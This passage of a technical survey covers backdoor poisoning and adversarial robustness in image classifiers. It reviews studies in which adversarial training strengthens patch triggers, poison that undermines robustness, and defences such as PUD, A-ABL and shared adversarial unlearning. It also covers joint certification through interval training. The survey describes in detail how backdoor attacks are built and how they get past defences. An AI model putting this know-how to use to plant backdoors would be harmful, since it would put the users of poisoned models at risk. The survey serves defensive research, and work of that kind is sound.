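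Training for certified robustness also made backdoor attacks more successful. Weng and colleagues tested interval bound propagation, which calculates the range each output could take when every pixel varies within a set range, and trains the network to be right even in the worst case. On MNIST, this raised backdoor success from 36% to 92%. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor already succeeded almost every time at a 5% poisoning rate, so they lowered the rate to 0.5%, and success rose from 82% to 100%. However, interval training also reduced the CIFAR-10 model's clean accuracy from 89% to 51%, which is too low for practical use.

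Weng and colleagues' explanation is that adversarial training makes a network rely on robust features, such as the sticker. An ordinary network can recognise the target class from non-robust features, so it relies little on the sticker, but PGD disrupts those features during adversarial training. A high-contrast sticker survives a change of 8 brightness levels and appears only on images of the target class, so it becomes one of the most dependable clues. To support this explanation, they plotted how strongly each pixel affected the prediction and found that the important pixels followed the visible objects more closely in the adversarially trained network.

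Two of their other results fit this explanation less well. One trigger, which they regard as a non-robust feature, removed the blue from a small region of the image, yet adversarial training still raised its success on CIFAR-10 from 34% to 72%. They also tried adding layers that smooth the network's internal features. Without adversarial training, these layers gave no protection against PGD on CIFAR-10. Even so, backdoor success rose from 64% to almost 100%.

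### Finding the poison and removing the backdoor

Weng and colleagues also tested two methods for finding poisoned images before the final model is trained: spectral signatures and activation clustering. Both train a preliminary network on the suspect data and compare its internal activations for images of one class, on the assumption that poisoned images will produce different activations from the rest. The researchers scored each method by the share of removed images that were poisoned. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, spectral signatures scored 82% on mislabelled poison with ordinary training and 50% on correctly labelled poison with adversarial training. Activation clustering scored 100% and 48% in the same two settings.

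A score of 50% is no better than chance. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so poisoning 5% of the whole training set poisons half of the target class, and removing images from that class at random would also score about 50%. With 1% poison, random removal would score 10%, and the two methods scored 10.6% and 9.6%.

These comparisons change the labels and the training method at the same time, so they can't show how much of the failure adversarial training causes. Mislabelled poison puts pictures of trucks among the cats, and such pictures should stand apart whatever the training method. A correctly labelled cat with a sticker still looks like a cat. To separate the two causes, someone would have to run the detectors on correctly labelled poison with ordinary training, and on mislabelled poison with adversarial training. (The backdoor success rates in the table don't have this problem, because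 the labels were correct under both kinds of training.)

Neural Cleanse worked better on the adversarially trained models. Besides flagging suspicious classes, it can repair a model. The defender pastes the reconstructed trigger onto images with varied labels and trains the model a little further, so that it learns to ignore the trigger. Against a complex watermark on ImageNet, the repair cut backdoor success from 96% to 40% in the ordinary model and from 50% to 4% in the adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-10, it cut success from nearly 100% to 39% in the ordinary model and from 93% to 1% in the adversarially trained one.

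The labels differ here too, but adversarial training could plausibly help Neural Cleanse, which can mistake a universal perturbation for a trigger. Adversarial training makes small perturbations less effective, so the search finds fewer false triggers. Weng and colleagues suggest combining the two as a quick way to resist both attacks. The combination would not stop AdvTrojan, which Neural Cleanse mostly failed to detect.

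### Patches, faint patterns and the training budget

Adversarial training can use perturbations other than changes to pixel values, and the choice matters a great deal. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) varied the type and size of the perturbation and tried several kinds of trigger.

The harmful effect appeared again with a small checkerboard patch and the usual pixel changes, but only up to a certain training budget. On CIFAR-10, backdoor success rose with the budget, reaching 100% at 12 brightness levels, so training with the customary 8 levels made the backdoor more successful. At 16 levels, backdoor success fell to almost zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%.

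A trigger made of a faint picture of Hello Kitty blended across the whole image gave the opposite result. Adversarial training with just 4 levels cut the attack's success rate from 98% to 5%, with clean accuracy at 87%.

Gao and colleagues then trained against spatial perturbations, which move pixels slightly without changing their values. This cut the patch's success from 100% to 3%, with clean accuracy at 84%. They suggest that the movement distorts the patch, so the model can't learn to depend on it. Against the blended picture, spatial training only reduced success to about 80%. Searching for the worst perturbation also mattered, because random movements that reduced clean accuracy by about the same amount left the patch working 45% of the time.

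A developer doesn't know which trigger to expect, so Gao and colleagues combined pixel changes of 2 levels with spatial movement. Averaged over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, backdoor success fell from 97% to 2%, and clean accuracy fell from 94% to 82%. On CIFAR-100, average backdoor success fell from 98% to 5%, though one trigger still worked 23% of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 76% to 56%. They did not report robust accuracy. Since 2 levels is a quarter of the usual evasion budget, the combined method may protect much less against evasion than standard adversarial training.

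Gao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, optimising the poison against an adversarially trained model, and it succeeded less than 3% of the time. This is only weak evidence that no adaptive attack would work, because the same method succeeded at most 49% of the time even against ordinary training. They attribute the limited success to the difficulty of the optimisation.

Pixel-based adversarial training doesn't always stop backdoors with faint triggers. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes a backdoor called Grond, whose trigger is itself a kind of adversarial perturbation. In three network architectures on CIFAR-10, adversarial training greatly improved accuracy under PGD but did not lower Grond's success rate.

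### Fitting less of the data

A large budget may remove even a patch because it limits how much of the training data the model can fit. For a small $\ell_2$ budget $\varepsilon$, the worst loss near an input is approximately

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_2$$

Adversarial training acts much like a penalty on how steeply the loss changes with the input. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* studies a penalty on the square of this slope and proves that, for kernel regression, a heavier penalty always makes the model less able to fit its training data. The penalty also reduces the model's sensitivity in the directions where it is most sensitive, which backdoors tend to create.

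The paper's experiments on a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR images show how high the price can be. An L-shaped trigger appeared on 2% of the training images, with wrong labels. Here are the results after 90 and 450 passes through the data:

| Penalty strength | Accuracy, 90 passes | Backdoor success, 90 passes | Accuracy, 450 passes | Backdoor success, 450 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
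| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

With the heaviest penalty and 90 passes, the backdoor hardly worked. Longer training recovered 4 points of accuracy but brought most of the backdoor back. The paper recommends longer training with the penalty to make models both accurate and robust, but these figures give little support for that. At about 79% accuracy, the backdoor succeeded 72% of the time with shorter training and 71% with longer training. The paper's claim to have produced the first networks immune to poisoning also seems too strong, since the protection in this table depended on stopping training early.

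Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, make a related theoretical argument that a learning problem is vulnerable to backdoors to the extent that the models can memorise arbitrary labels for inputs unlike the real data without changing their answers on the real data. For example, if all the real inputs have the value zero in some direction, the training data doesn't constrain a linear classifier's weight in that direction, so an attacker can use that direction for a trigger.

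Adversarial training can also expose the poison in some cases. Suppose an attacker adds a faint trigger to a picture of a truck and labels the result "cat". If the perturbation budget used in training is at least as large as the trigger, the model must classify everything close to the clean picture as "truck", including the version with the trigger. But that version is labelled "cat" in the training set, so no model can fit both labels and the training loss can't reach zero.

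Manoj and Blum prove a version of this for linear classifiers whose classes are separated by a known margin, when the trigger moves an input by no more than the margin. If enough examples are poisoned, training that enforces the margin can't fit the data perfectly, so a developer who knows that clean data would allow a perfect fit can conclude that something is wrong. This check is harder to apply to photographs, because adversarial training often leaves a substantial loss even on clean data.

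A correctly labelled trigger creates no such contradiction, which helps to explain why Weng and colleagues' sticker did so well. Wrong labels don't help the defender when the trigger exceeds the budget, as a black-and-white checkerboard does by changing some pixels by far more than 8 levels.

### Poison without a trigger

Adversarial training works much more reliably against poison that aims to lower accuracy. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, considered an attacker who changes every training image slightly and leaves the labels correct, so that the trained model does badly on normal inputs. Let $D$ be the clean data and $\hat{D}$ the poisoned data, with each image moved by at most $\varepsilon$. They prove that for any model $f$

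$$R_{\text{nat}}(f, D) \;\le\; R_{\text{adv}}(f, \hat{D})$$

where $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the average loss with no evasion, and $R_{\text{adv}}$ is the average of the worst losses within distance $\varepsilon$. Each clean image lies within $\varepsilon$ of its poisoned version. A model that is right everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned images is therefore right on the clean ones too. Adversarial training on poisoned data does make the model robust around the wrong points, but here the right points are close enough to benefit.

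The experiments agree with the theorem. Six attacks on CIFAR-10, each with a budget of 8 levels, reduced the accuracy of ordinary models to between 9% and 61%. One of these attacks adds a fixed random pattern to all the images of a class. It took about six seconds to prepare and reduced accuracy to 10%, the level of guessing. Adversarial training raised accuracy to between 83% and 87% for all six attacks, close to the 85% it gives on clean data. Random noise of the same size hardly helped as a defence.

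If the developer's data turns out to be clean, this protection lowers accuracy, since ordinary training on clean data reaches 95%. The developer also has to guess the attacker's budget. In further tests, a training budget that was too small left much of the damage in place, and one that was too large lowered accuracy slightly.

Targeted poisoning needs a different defence if the developer wants to keep more accuracy. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), Geiping, Fowl and colleagues replaced the adversarial examples in training with poisons generated during training. At each step, the trainer randomly assigns about three-quarters of a batch as poisons and the rest as targets, and gives the targets a wrong label. The trainer then alters the poison images so that learning from them would push the model towards the wrong label on the targets. The model then trains on all the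 images with their correct labels, which teaches it to classify the targets correctly despite the poison.

For networks trained from scratch, this defence cut the success of the strongest attack tested from 90% to zero, and the success of MetaPoison from 70% to 10%. The attackers knew about the defence and had prepared their poison on models trained with it. The table compares defences in a setting that is easier for the attacker, where the victim retrains only the last layer of a network that the attacker already has.

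| Defence | Poison success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% |
| Standard adversarial training, 8 levels | 5% | 77.8% |
| Training against poisons | 10% | 88.6% |
| Spectral signatures | 0% | 92.1% |

Each success rate comes from 20 attempts, so 5% is one success and 10% is two. The difference in clean accuracy between the two training methods is much more significant. Spectral signatures did better than both methods here, because this attack makes many poison images resemble the target inside the network, which makes them easy to filter out. But in the tests that trained networks from scratch, Geiping and colleagues found that filters gave much weaker protection than training against poisons.

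Patch triggers are again harder, since the trainer would have to search for the worst possible patch at every step. The method isn't designed to prevent evasion either. A developer who replaces standard adversarial training with it regains 11 points of accuracy in this setting but can't count on the same resistance to PGD.

### Poison that undermines adversarial training

The 2021 theorem guarantees accuracy on clean inputs but leaves no margin against evasion. If the poison moves a training image by $\varepsilon$ and an attacker later moves the corresponding test image by $\varepsilon$ in the opposite direction, the two end up $2\varepsilon$ apart, and the test image falls outside the region that training covered. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) exploited this gap in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, designing poison that leaves an adversarially trained model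 accurate but easy to evade.

The poison makes the training images easier to classify. Suppose an image has one strong feature, which averages $1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, and many weak features, which average only $\eta$ and $-\eta$. An evasion attacker who can move every feature by $\varepsilon = 2\eta$ can reverse all the weak features, so a robust model should use only the strong one.

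The poisoner raises each weak feature from $\eta$ to $\eta + \varepsilon$. Adversarial training with budget $\varepsilon$ then subtracts $\varepsilon$, which brings the feature back to $\eta$. The weak features still predict the label, so the model learns to rely on them. At inference they start at $\eta$, and the evasion attacker reverses their sign. With $\eta = 0.01$, noise of standard deviation 0.3 and 30,000 weak features, a model that used only the strong feature would keep more than 99% accuracy under evasion, while the model trained on the poisoned data would keep less than 1%.

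In this example the trainer can fix the problem by raising the budget to $\varepsilon + \eta$. Tao and colleagues prove that training with a budget of $2\varepsilon$ is enough for any data and any poison limited to $\varepsilon$, because that budget covers the poison and the evasion together. The guarantee assumes that training achieves a low loss at the larger budget, which may be hard on real images.

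On CIFAR-10, with 8 levels for both the poison and the evasion attack, the results were:

| Training data | Budget in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 levels | 82.2% | 47.0% |
| Poisoned | 8 levels | 88.1% | 35.4% |
| Poisoned | 14 levels | 80.0% | 48.6% |

Clean accuracy rose by 6 points, so a developer who validated only on clean images would think the poisoned dataset was better. Testing a model trained on clean data against evasion would not reveal the problem either. On three other image datasets, clean accuracy rose by 2 to 7 points and robust accuracy fell by 6 to 15. Poisons that other researchers designed to lower clean accuracy did little damage to robustness, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 45% and 47%.

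The attacker needs control of nearly the whole dataset. When four-fifths of the images were clean, accuracy under PGD was 50.6%, the same as with no poison. Tao and colleagues give the example of an organisation that has agreed to release its own data but doesn't want competitors to build robust models from it.

A training budget of 14 levels restored the lost robustness, but clean accuracy was slightly lower than with training on clean data. Finding the right budget took repeated training runs, and a developer who suspects poison usually won't know how large the poison is.

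### What theory says about backdoors and robustness

The experiments leave open whether backdoors and robustness are connected in general, for every possible training method. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, prove that for every learnable classification task at least one of the following exists:

- A watermark. Someone can train an accurate model together with secret inputs that look ordinary. People who receive the model can't answer these inputs correctly, even though somebody with the trainer's resources could learn to do so from scratch. An owner could use the secret inputs to prove that a model is theirs, and a criminal could use them as a backdoor.
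- A defence. Someone can train an accurate model that, whatever inputs an attacker submits, either gets most of them right or raises an alarm. It must not raise the alarm on normal inputs.
- A transferable attack. Someone can produce ordinary-looking inputs that cause errors in every model that anyone with similar resources could train.

The proof treats watermarking as a game between a trainer who plants the watermark and an opponent who tries to remove it. Each may use any circuit up to a certain size, so the game is finite and has an equilibrium. If the remover does well at equilibrium, the developer can use the remover's strategy as a defence, running it on incoming inputs and raising an alarm when its answers differ too often from the model's. If the remover does badly, no opponent within the remover's size limit can do well against the secret inputs. Those inputs are a watermark if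 a well-resourced person who trains a new model can answer them correctly, and a transferable attack otherwise.

The computational limits are severe. If learning the task takes a circuit of size $S$, the watermark is secure only against removers, and the defence only against attackers, smaller than about $\sqrt{S}$, ignoring a logarithmic factor. If training takes $10^{18}$ operations, for example, the guarantee covers only attackers limited to roughly $10^9$ operations, which a laptop can carry out in about a second. The transferable attack, by contrast, works against defenders with resources up to $S$. The result also holds only for some input sizes, and not necessarily for all large ones.

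The theorem also does not establish a trade-off, because it guarantees at least one of the three and a task can have more. Głuch and colleagues construct tasks with both a watermark and a defence, using models of bounded VC dimension, a measure of how many inputs a class of models can label in every possible way. For these tasks, a defence exists even against attackers with unlimited computation, while the watermark is secure only against very fast opponents. So a task that allows robust models may or may not allow backdoors, and the theorem does not imply that making a particular network more robust will make it easier to poison.

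Their example of a transferable attack relies on encryption. Half the inputs in the task are encrypted, and the attacker encrypts points near the boundary between classes, where models make most of their errors. Defenders can't tell these from other encrypted points. This task allows several correct answers for one input, so it falls outside the main theorem. They also prove that any task with a transferable attack contains a basic ingredient of cryptography, which suggests that such attacks need computationally hard tasks.

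The attackers in this theory also differ from those in the experiments. They can change pixels without limit, but their inputs must be indistinguishable from normal ones, which rules out a visible sticker. Whoever plants the watermark trains the whole model, as a dishonest contractor would.

### Which conditions decide the effect

The evidence suggests that adversarial training makes a model more vulnerable to backdoors when its perturbations leave the trigger intact but spoil other features the model could have used. Pixel changes of 8 levels have this effect when the trigger is a high-contrast patch, but spatial movements don't. The harm is more likely when the poisoned examples are correctly labelled, because the trigger is then consistent with what the model is learning. A large enough perturbation budget can reverse the effect, but by then the model has usually lost a lot of accuracy.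 Grond suggests that these conditions are incomplete, because its trigger is faint and should have failed under them, but it succeeded.

If the poison has no trigger, a training budget equal to the poison's is enough to recover accuracy on clean inputs. Resisting evasion as well may require up to twice that budget.

The developer chooses the perturbation and budget used in training, while the attacker chooses the trigger and labels, so an attacker who can guess how the developer will train has an advantage. PGD with a budget of 8 brightness levels has been standard for small photographs since 2017, and an attacker who expects it can choose a small, correctly labelled patch. A developer can make that patch less reliable by adding spatial perturbations to the training, and can test the result by training on a copy of the data poisoned with both patches and faint patterns.

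## Defences designed for both attacks

Adversarial training on poisoned data can strengthen a backdoor, but a defender can use evasion attacks to remove one. An evasion attack on a backdoored model often pushes images into the backdoor's target class, so the defender can train against those images without having seen the trigger.

### Adversarial examples that resemble triggered images

Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, ran untargeted evasion attacks, which count any wrong answer as a success, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. When the model had no backdoor, its wrong answers were spread almost evenly across the classes. When it had one, more than 40% of the adversarial examples were classified as the backdoor's target class, even though the attack used no information about the trigger or the target. The same pattern appeared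 with several kinds of trigger and on two other image datasets. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2023) had already described this pattern in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via Connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*.

Niu and colleagues also measured distances between images in the output of the network's last layer before the final decision. On CIFAR-10, a backdoored model's adversarial examples were 0.75 to 0.97 away from triggered images on average, depending on the backdoor, and 1.60 to 2.64 away from adversarial examples made on a model without a backdoor. Niu and colleagues suspect that the perturbation and the trigger activate the same neurons.

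The distances are weaker evidence for this than they look, because images that a model puts in the same class tend to be close together in that layer, whatever caused the classification. A comparison with ordinary images of the target class would help show whether the resemblance is related to the trigger.

Their theorem covers a linear classifier with $K$ classes, where the attacker adds a fixed pattern $P$ to $\ell$ training images. Let $r$ be the perturbation that an evasion attack finds, $r_P$ the part of it along the trigger, and $\tau$ the margin by which the classifier separates clean images. Under some conditions on the margin and the evasion budget,

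$$\frac{|r_P|}{|r|} \ge \frac{c\,a}{\sqrt{c^2a^2 + (a+b)^2}}, \qquad a = \ell|P|^2,\quad b = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,K}{e^{\tau}+K},\quad c = \sqrt{2}-1$$

More poison or a stronger trigger makes $a$ larger and raises the bound, but never above about 0.38. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a random direction would typically have a cosine similarity below 0.02 with the trigger, so the perturbation leans strongly towards the trigger. But even at its highest, the bound allows an angle of up to 68 degrees between them, which hardly justifies the paper's description of the two as very similar.

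Triggered inputs resemble adversarial examples, so *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods* adapts four detectors of adversarial examples to look for triggered inputs. *Adversarial Backdoor Defense in CLIP* (Kuang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same resemblance to defend CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions.

### Erasing a backdoor by adversarial fine-tuning

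A defender with a backdoored model and a few clean images can use the likeness as follows:

1. Run an untargeted evasion attack on the clean images. Many of the resulting adversarial examples excite features that the trigger would also excite.
2. Give each adversarial example the correct label of the original image, and train the model further on them.
3. Train briefly on the unaltered clean images, to recover accuracy lost in the second step.

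The second step weakens the backdoor because it changes what the trigger's features predict. In the poisoned data, these features nearly always appeared with the target label, so relying on them lowered the training loss. In the new data, they appear with all ten class labels. A model that still predicts "airplane" whenever it detects them will usually be wrong, so training reduces their influence.

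Weng and colleagues found that adversarial training made backdoors stronger, but in a different setting. They trained on poisoned data from the start, and the sticker always came with the target label. Niu and colleagues begin with a finished model whose adversarial examples already resemble triggered images, and they fine-tune it on data with little or no poison.

They tested the method against five backdoors on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and ten classes of ImageNet. Each cell below gives the percentages for clean accuracy and then backdoor success on CIFAR-10. Both kinds of fine-tuning used clean images amounting to 5% of the training set.

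| Trigger | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning | Full method (PUD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 94.7 / 100 | 85.8 / 6.5 | 94.2 / 1.1 | 93.3 / 1.4 |
| Blended picture | 94.6 / 100 | 87.5 / 11.3 | 94.0 / 0.9 | 92.0 / 0.6 |
| Wave pattern | 94.8 / 99.0 | 87.3 / 4.1 | 93.4 / 1.4 | 92.5 / 0.3 |
| Pattern that varies by image | 94.7 / 99.2 | 94.0 / 8.8 | 93.0 / 1.1 | 92.3 / 0.5 |
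| Slight warping (WaNet) | 94.2 / 99.5 | 93.4 / 12.8 | 94.3 / 0.5 | 94.1 / 0.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning already removed most of each backdoor on CIFAR-10, so the adversarial examples account only for the further reduction. They made more difference on the ImageNet classes, where the patch still worked 96% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 2% of the time after adversarial fine-tuning.

The full method, Progressive Unified Defense (PUD), does not need a clean dataset. Niu and colleagues gave it a random 10% of the training set, including poisoned images. PUD first runs an existing filter that looks for statistical outliers. It then repeats the fine-tuning in rounds and averages the weights of the successive models. After each round, it compares the repaired model's output on each image with the original model's. The outputs should differ most on images with the trigger, so PUD removes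 those images and trains the model to unlearn their labels. When the CIFAR-10 training set contained 500 poisoned images, PUD found at least 499 of them for each of three triggers.

As the backdoor fades, the adversarial examples should stop resembling triggered images, and the fine-tuning turns into ordinary adversarial training. Niu and colleagues rely on that adversarial training to protect against evasion. For one CIFAR-10 model with the blended trigger, they report that the repair reduced clean accuracy from 94.7% to 92.0% and backdoor success from 100% to 0.6%, and raised accuracy under PGD from 0.2% to 59.4%.

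In a separate comparison, PUD had 76% accuracy under PGD and 92% on clean images, while standard adversarial training had 77% and 89%. It is unclear whether that PUD model ever had a backdoor. The main text also doesn't state PGD's budget, which was probably smaller than usual, because adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models in the other studies kept only 45–50% accuracy at the standard budget of 8 brightness levels. The comparison may still be fair to both methods, but the 76% is weak evidence of how PUD would do at that standard budget.

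### Filtering first, then training adversarially

PUD can repair a model that somebody else trained. A developer who trains a model on suspect data can intervene earlier, as Zhao and Wressnegger (2024) propose in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*. Their method, A-ABL, builds on the finding of Gao and colleagues that standard adversarial training suppresses many faint triggers but not patches. It removes the patches first, in three stages:

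1. Train a model normally on all the data for 20 passes, so that any backdoor has a chance to form.
2. Attack every training image with a budget of just 2 brightness levels. This is enough to change the model's answer on most clean images, but seldom on images with a patch, because the patch ties them so firmly to the target class. Discard the images that resist. The method sets the cut-off automatically, from the gap between images with low and high loss.
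3. Train a new model from scratch on the remaining images, using PGD with the usual 8 levels.

The developer needs no clean data. The table shows what the filter and the adversarial training each contribute on CIFAR-10, where 10% of the training images carried the trigger (5% for the correctly labelled patch).

| Trigger | Poison left after filtering | Backdoor success, filtering only | Backdoor success, adversarial training only | Backdoor success, A-ABL |
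|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.13% | 4.5% | 100% | 1.3% |
| Patch, correct labels | 0.00% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Pattern that varies by image | 0.32% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 6.9% |
| Blended picture | 10.0% | 100% | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 11.5% | 98.6% | 3.6% | 3.3% |

The filter removed nearly all the images with patches but almost none of those with faint triggers, which adversarial training then dealt with. Defending against the pattern that varies by image took both stages. About 130 poisoned images got through the filter, enough to plant a working backdoor under ordinary training, but under adversarial training they mostly failed. Without the filter, the same trigger succeeded almost every time, even under adversarial training.

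Across seven backdoors, A-ABL averaged 82.9% clean accuracy, 47.2% accuracy under PGD and 3.0% backdoor success. Adversarial training alone averaged similar accuracy, 83.4% clean and 46.7% under PGD, but 59.2% backdoor success. The results were similar on traffic signs and on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, though accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was only about 42% to begin with.

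A developer whose data is clean pays roughly the usual price of adversarial training. On clean traffic signs the filter threw away half the images, yet accuracy fell by only 2 points compared with adversarial training on all of them. Heavy poisoning can do more damage. When 20% of CIFAR-10 images carried the WaNet trigger, clean accuracy dropped to 72% and the backdoor still worked 14% of the time. (WaNet also adds decoy images, so the attacker had altered 60% of the dataset.)

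### Unlearning shared adversarial examples

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, also repair a finished model with 5% clean data, but they focus on adversarial examples that push the original and repaired models into the same wrong class. They prove that any triggered image that still works on both models is one of these examples, provided the trigger fits within the perturbation budget. On Tiny ImageNet with a blended trigger, their method cut backdoor success to 0.02% with 51% clean accuracy, while ordinary adversarial fine-tuning left backdoor success at 38% and clean accuracy at 46%. Niu and colleagues report backdoor success of roughly 1% after similar fine-tuning on other datasets, so the simpler method may depend heavily on its settings. The budget is very large, at 51 brightness levels, but WaNet's changes on Tiny ImageNet exceeded it, and the repair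 failed. Removing the backdoor also doesn't guarantee correct answers, because the training rewards the repaired model for giving a different answer from the original, even a wrong one. In one repaired CIFAR-10 network, a patch sent only 0.08% of images to the target class, but the network classified 33% of patched images correctly, compared with 87% of clean ones.

### Whether the protection is joint

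PUD and A-ABL both do well on separate tests of backdoors and evasion. Niu and colleagues measured backdoor success on triggered images without a perturbation, and accuracy under PGD on images without a trigger, as did Zhao and Wressnegger. The "robust accuracy" that Wei and colleagues report is the share of triggered images classified correctly, so it doesn't measure resistance to evasion. In their main experiments, none of the three teams tested a finished model on new images that carried both a trigger and a perturbation designed to exploit it.

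Zhao and Wressnegger perturbed poisoned training images after applying A-ABL and found that the model still didn't associate them with the target class. But the perturbation raised the loss on the attacker's label, so it seems to have pushed the images away from the target class, whereas an attacker would push them towards it.

A low backdoor success rate doesn't show that a model can resist a trigger combined with a perturbation, because the rate counts only the top class. For example, a repaired model might give a cat image containing the trigger a 55% probability of being a cat and 40% of being an airplane. The tester records a failed backdoor, but a slight perturbation might be enough to change the prediction to airplane. Adversarial training offers some protection, but only near the images used in training. A patch can move an image well outside that region, and a faint trigger uses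 up part of the distance that the training covers.

AdvTrojan would be a hard test for the two repair methods, PUD and shared adversarial unlearning. Its trigger leaves the model's answer unchanged and only removes its resistance to perturbation. PUD generates its adversarial examples from images that mostly lack the trigger, and on those images an AdvTrojan model already behaves like an adversarially trained one. That step would not reproduce the trigger, so the fine-tuning would probably leave the backdoor in place. Shared adversarial unlearning has the same weakness. A-ABL is less exposed to a dishonest contractor because the developer trains the final model.

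### Attackers who know the defence

All three teams tested published backdoors that were not designed to defeat these defences. Someone attacking A-ABL would want a trigger that looks fragile in the second stage, where images are filtered, but survives adversarial training in the third. Weng and colleagues' sticker on ImageNet may come close. It hardly worked on a normally trained model, so the filter might not flag the images that carry it, but adversarial training made it effective. Grond, the faint trigger that survived adversarial training, is another candidate. The correctly labelled patch that A-ABL did stop was much easier to detect, because the attacker had poisoned half of the target class and distorted those images by up to 16 levels, which pushes a normally trained model to rely on the patch.

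A simpler option for an attacker who knows about shared adversarial unlearning is to use a trigger larger than the perturbation budget. WaNet's trigger exceeded the budget on Tiny ImageNet, although its inventors had not planned this.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, reviewed 183 backdoor defences and found that only about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. They also ran more than 3,000 experiments on a selection of defences. The selection did not include PUD, A-ABL or shared adversarial unlearning, but it did include two related methods.

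*Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer defence that isolates suspicious training images and uses adversarial labels to break their link with the target class. Yin and colleagues reported better results than existing defences against six backdoors. In a retest on CIFAR-100, backdoor success was often close to zero, but average clean accuracy was only about 3%, even when the data contained no poison. Another method, I-BAU, searches for a single perturbation that fools the model on many images and trains the model to ignore it. It kept about 40% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 but lost nearly all of it on the full ImageNet.

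Abad and colleagues used each method's default settings and acknowledge that this probably understates what some methods can do. A developer could tune the settings to recover clean accuracy, but without knowing the trigger they couldn't check whether the tuning had restored the backdoor.

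## Proofs that cover training and inference together

A certificate covers every attack within its limits, so a defender who has one doesn't have to guess the trigger or anticipate how attackers will adapt. But separate certificates against poisoning and evasion don't cover a joint attack, which gives an altered input to a model with poisoned weights. The poisoning certificate guarantees the answer only on an unaltered input, and the evasion certificate guarantees the answers around an input only for one particular set of weights. In the threshold classifier, the test point at 0.8 would have had both certificates, and the joint attack still succeeded. In *PECAN*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) broke certified defences of both kinds with existing backdoor attacks.

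There are two main ways to prove something about training and inference together. One is to track every value the weights could take during training. The other is to train many models on different or randomly altered data and count their votes.

### Training on intervals

FullCert, the 2024 certifier by Lorenz and colleagues, takes the first approach. It treats training and prediction as one long calculation that starts from the training set and the test input. For every number in the calculation, it keeps an interval that is sure to contain all the values an attacker could produce:

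1. Replace each value $v$ in the training inputs with the interval from $v-\epsilon$ to $v+\epsilon$. The labels and the starting weights stay exact.
2. Run the forward pass on these intervals, so that the output of each layer and the loss become intervals too.
3. Run the backward pass in the same way, which gives an interval for the gradient of each weight.
4. Multiply each gradient interval by the learning rate and subtract it from the weight. The weight is now an interval. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until training ends.
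5. Replace each value in the test input with an interval of radius $\epsilon'$ and run it through the network with the interval weights.

FullCert certifies the prediction if every combination of weights and input in these intervals gives the right class. The intervals also contain combinations that no attacker could produce, so FullCert may fail to certify a safe prediction, but it won't certify an unsafe one, barring rounding errors. Like most certifiers, it considers the worst dataset separately for each test input.

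Exact verification is feasible only for tiny problems. Even with fixed weights, deciding whether any small change to one input can alter a network's output is NP-complete, and a joint proof must also cover thousands of training steps.

### One weight, four updates

A model with one weight shows where the intervals go wrong. It predicts $wx$ for an input $x$ and trains on one example with $x = 1$ and target 1, using the loss $\frac{1}{2}(wx-1)^2$. The gradient is $(wx-1)x$. The weight starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the attacker may change $x$ by up to 0.1.

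In the first update $wx = 0$, so the gradient is $-x$, which lies between −1.1 and −0.9. Subtracting half of it puts the new weight between 0.45 and 0.55, and so far this interval is exact.

In the second update, $wx$ lies between $0.45 \times 0.9 = 0.405$ and $0.55 \times 1.1 = 0.605$. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by $x$ gives a gradient between −0.655 and −0.356. The weight's lower bound becomes $0.45 + 0.178 = 0.628$ and its upper bound becomes $0.55 + 0.327 = 0.877$, so the interval widens from 0.10 to 0.25.

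Real training would have brought the possible weights closer together, because a weight of 0.55 is nearer to the best value than a weight of 0.45 and so takes a smaller step. Interval arithmetic ignores this connection. To find the new upper end, it combines the highest old weight with the largest step, although the largest steps happen when the weight is low. Writing $r$ for an interval's radius, $\lambda$ for the learning rate and $g_t$ for the gradient at step $t$, subtraction always gives

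$$r_{w_{t+1}} = r_{w_t} + \lambda\, r_{g_t}$$

A radius can't be negative, so the interval around a weight can never shrink, whatever the data. Here are the first four updates:

| Update | FullCert's interval | Weights that training can really reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.63 to 0.88 | 0.72 to 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.64 to 1.12 | 0.85 to 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.52 to 1.35 | 0.89 to 0.97 |

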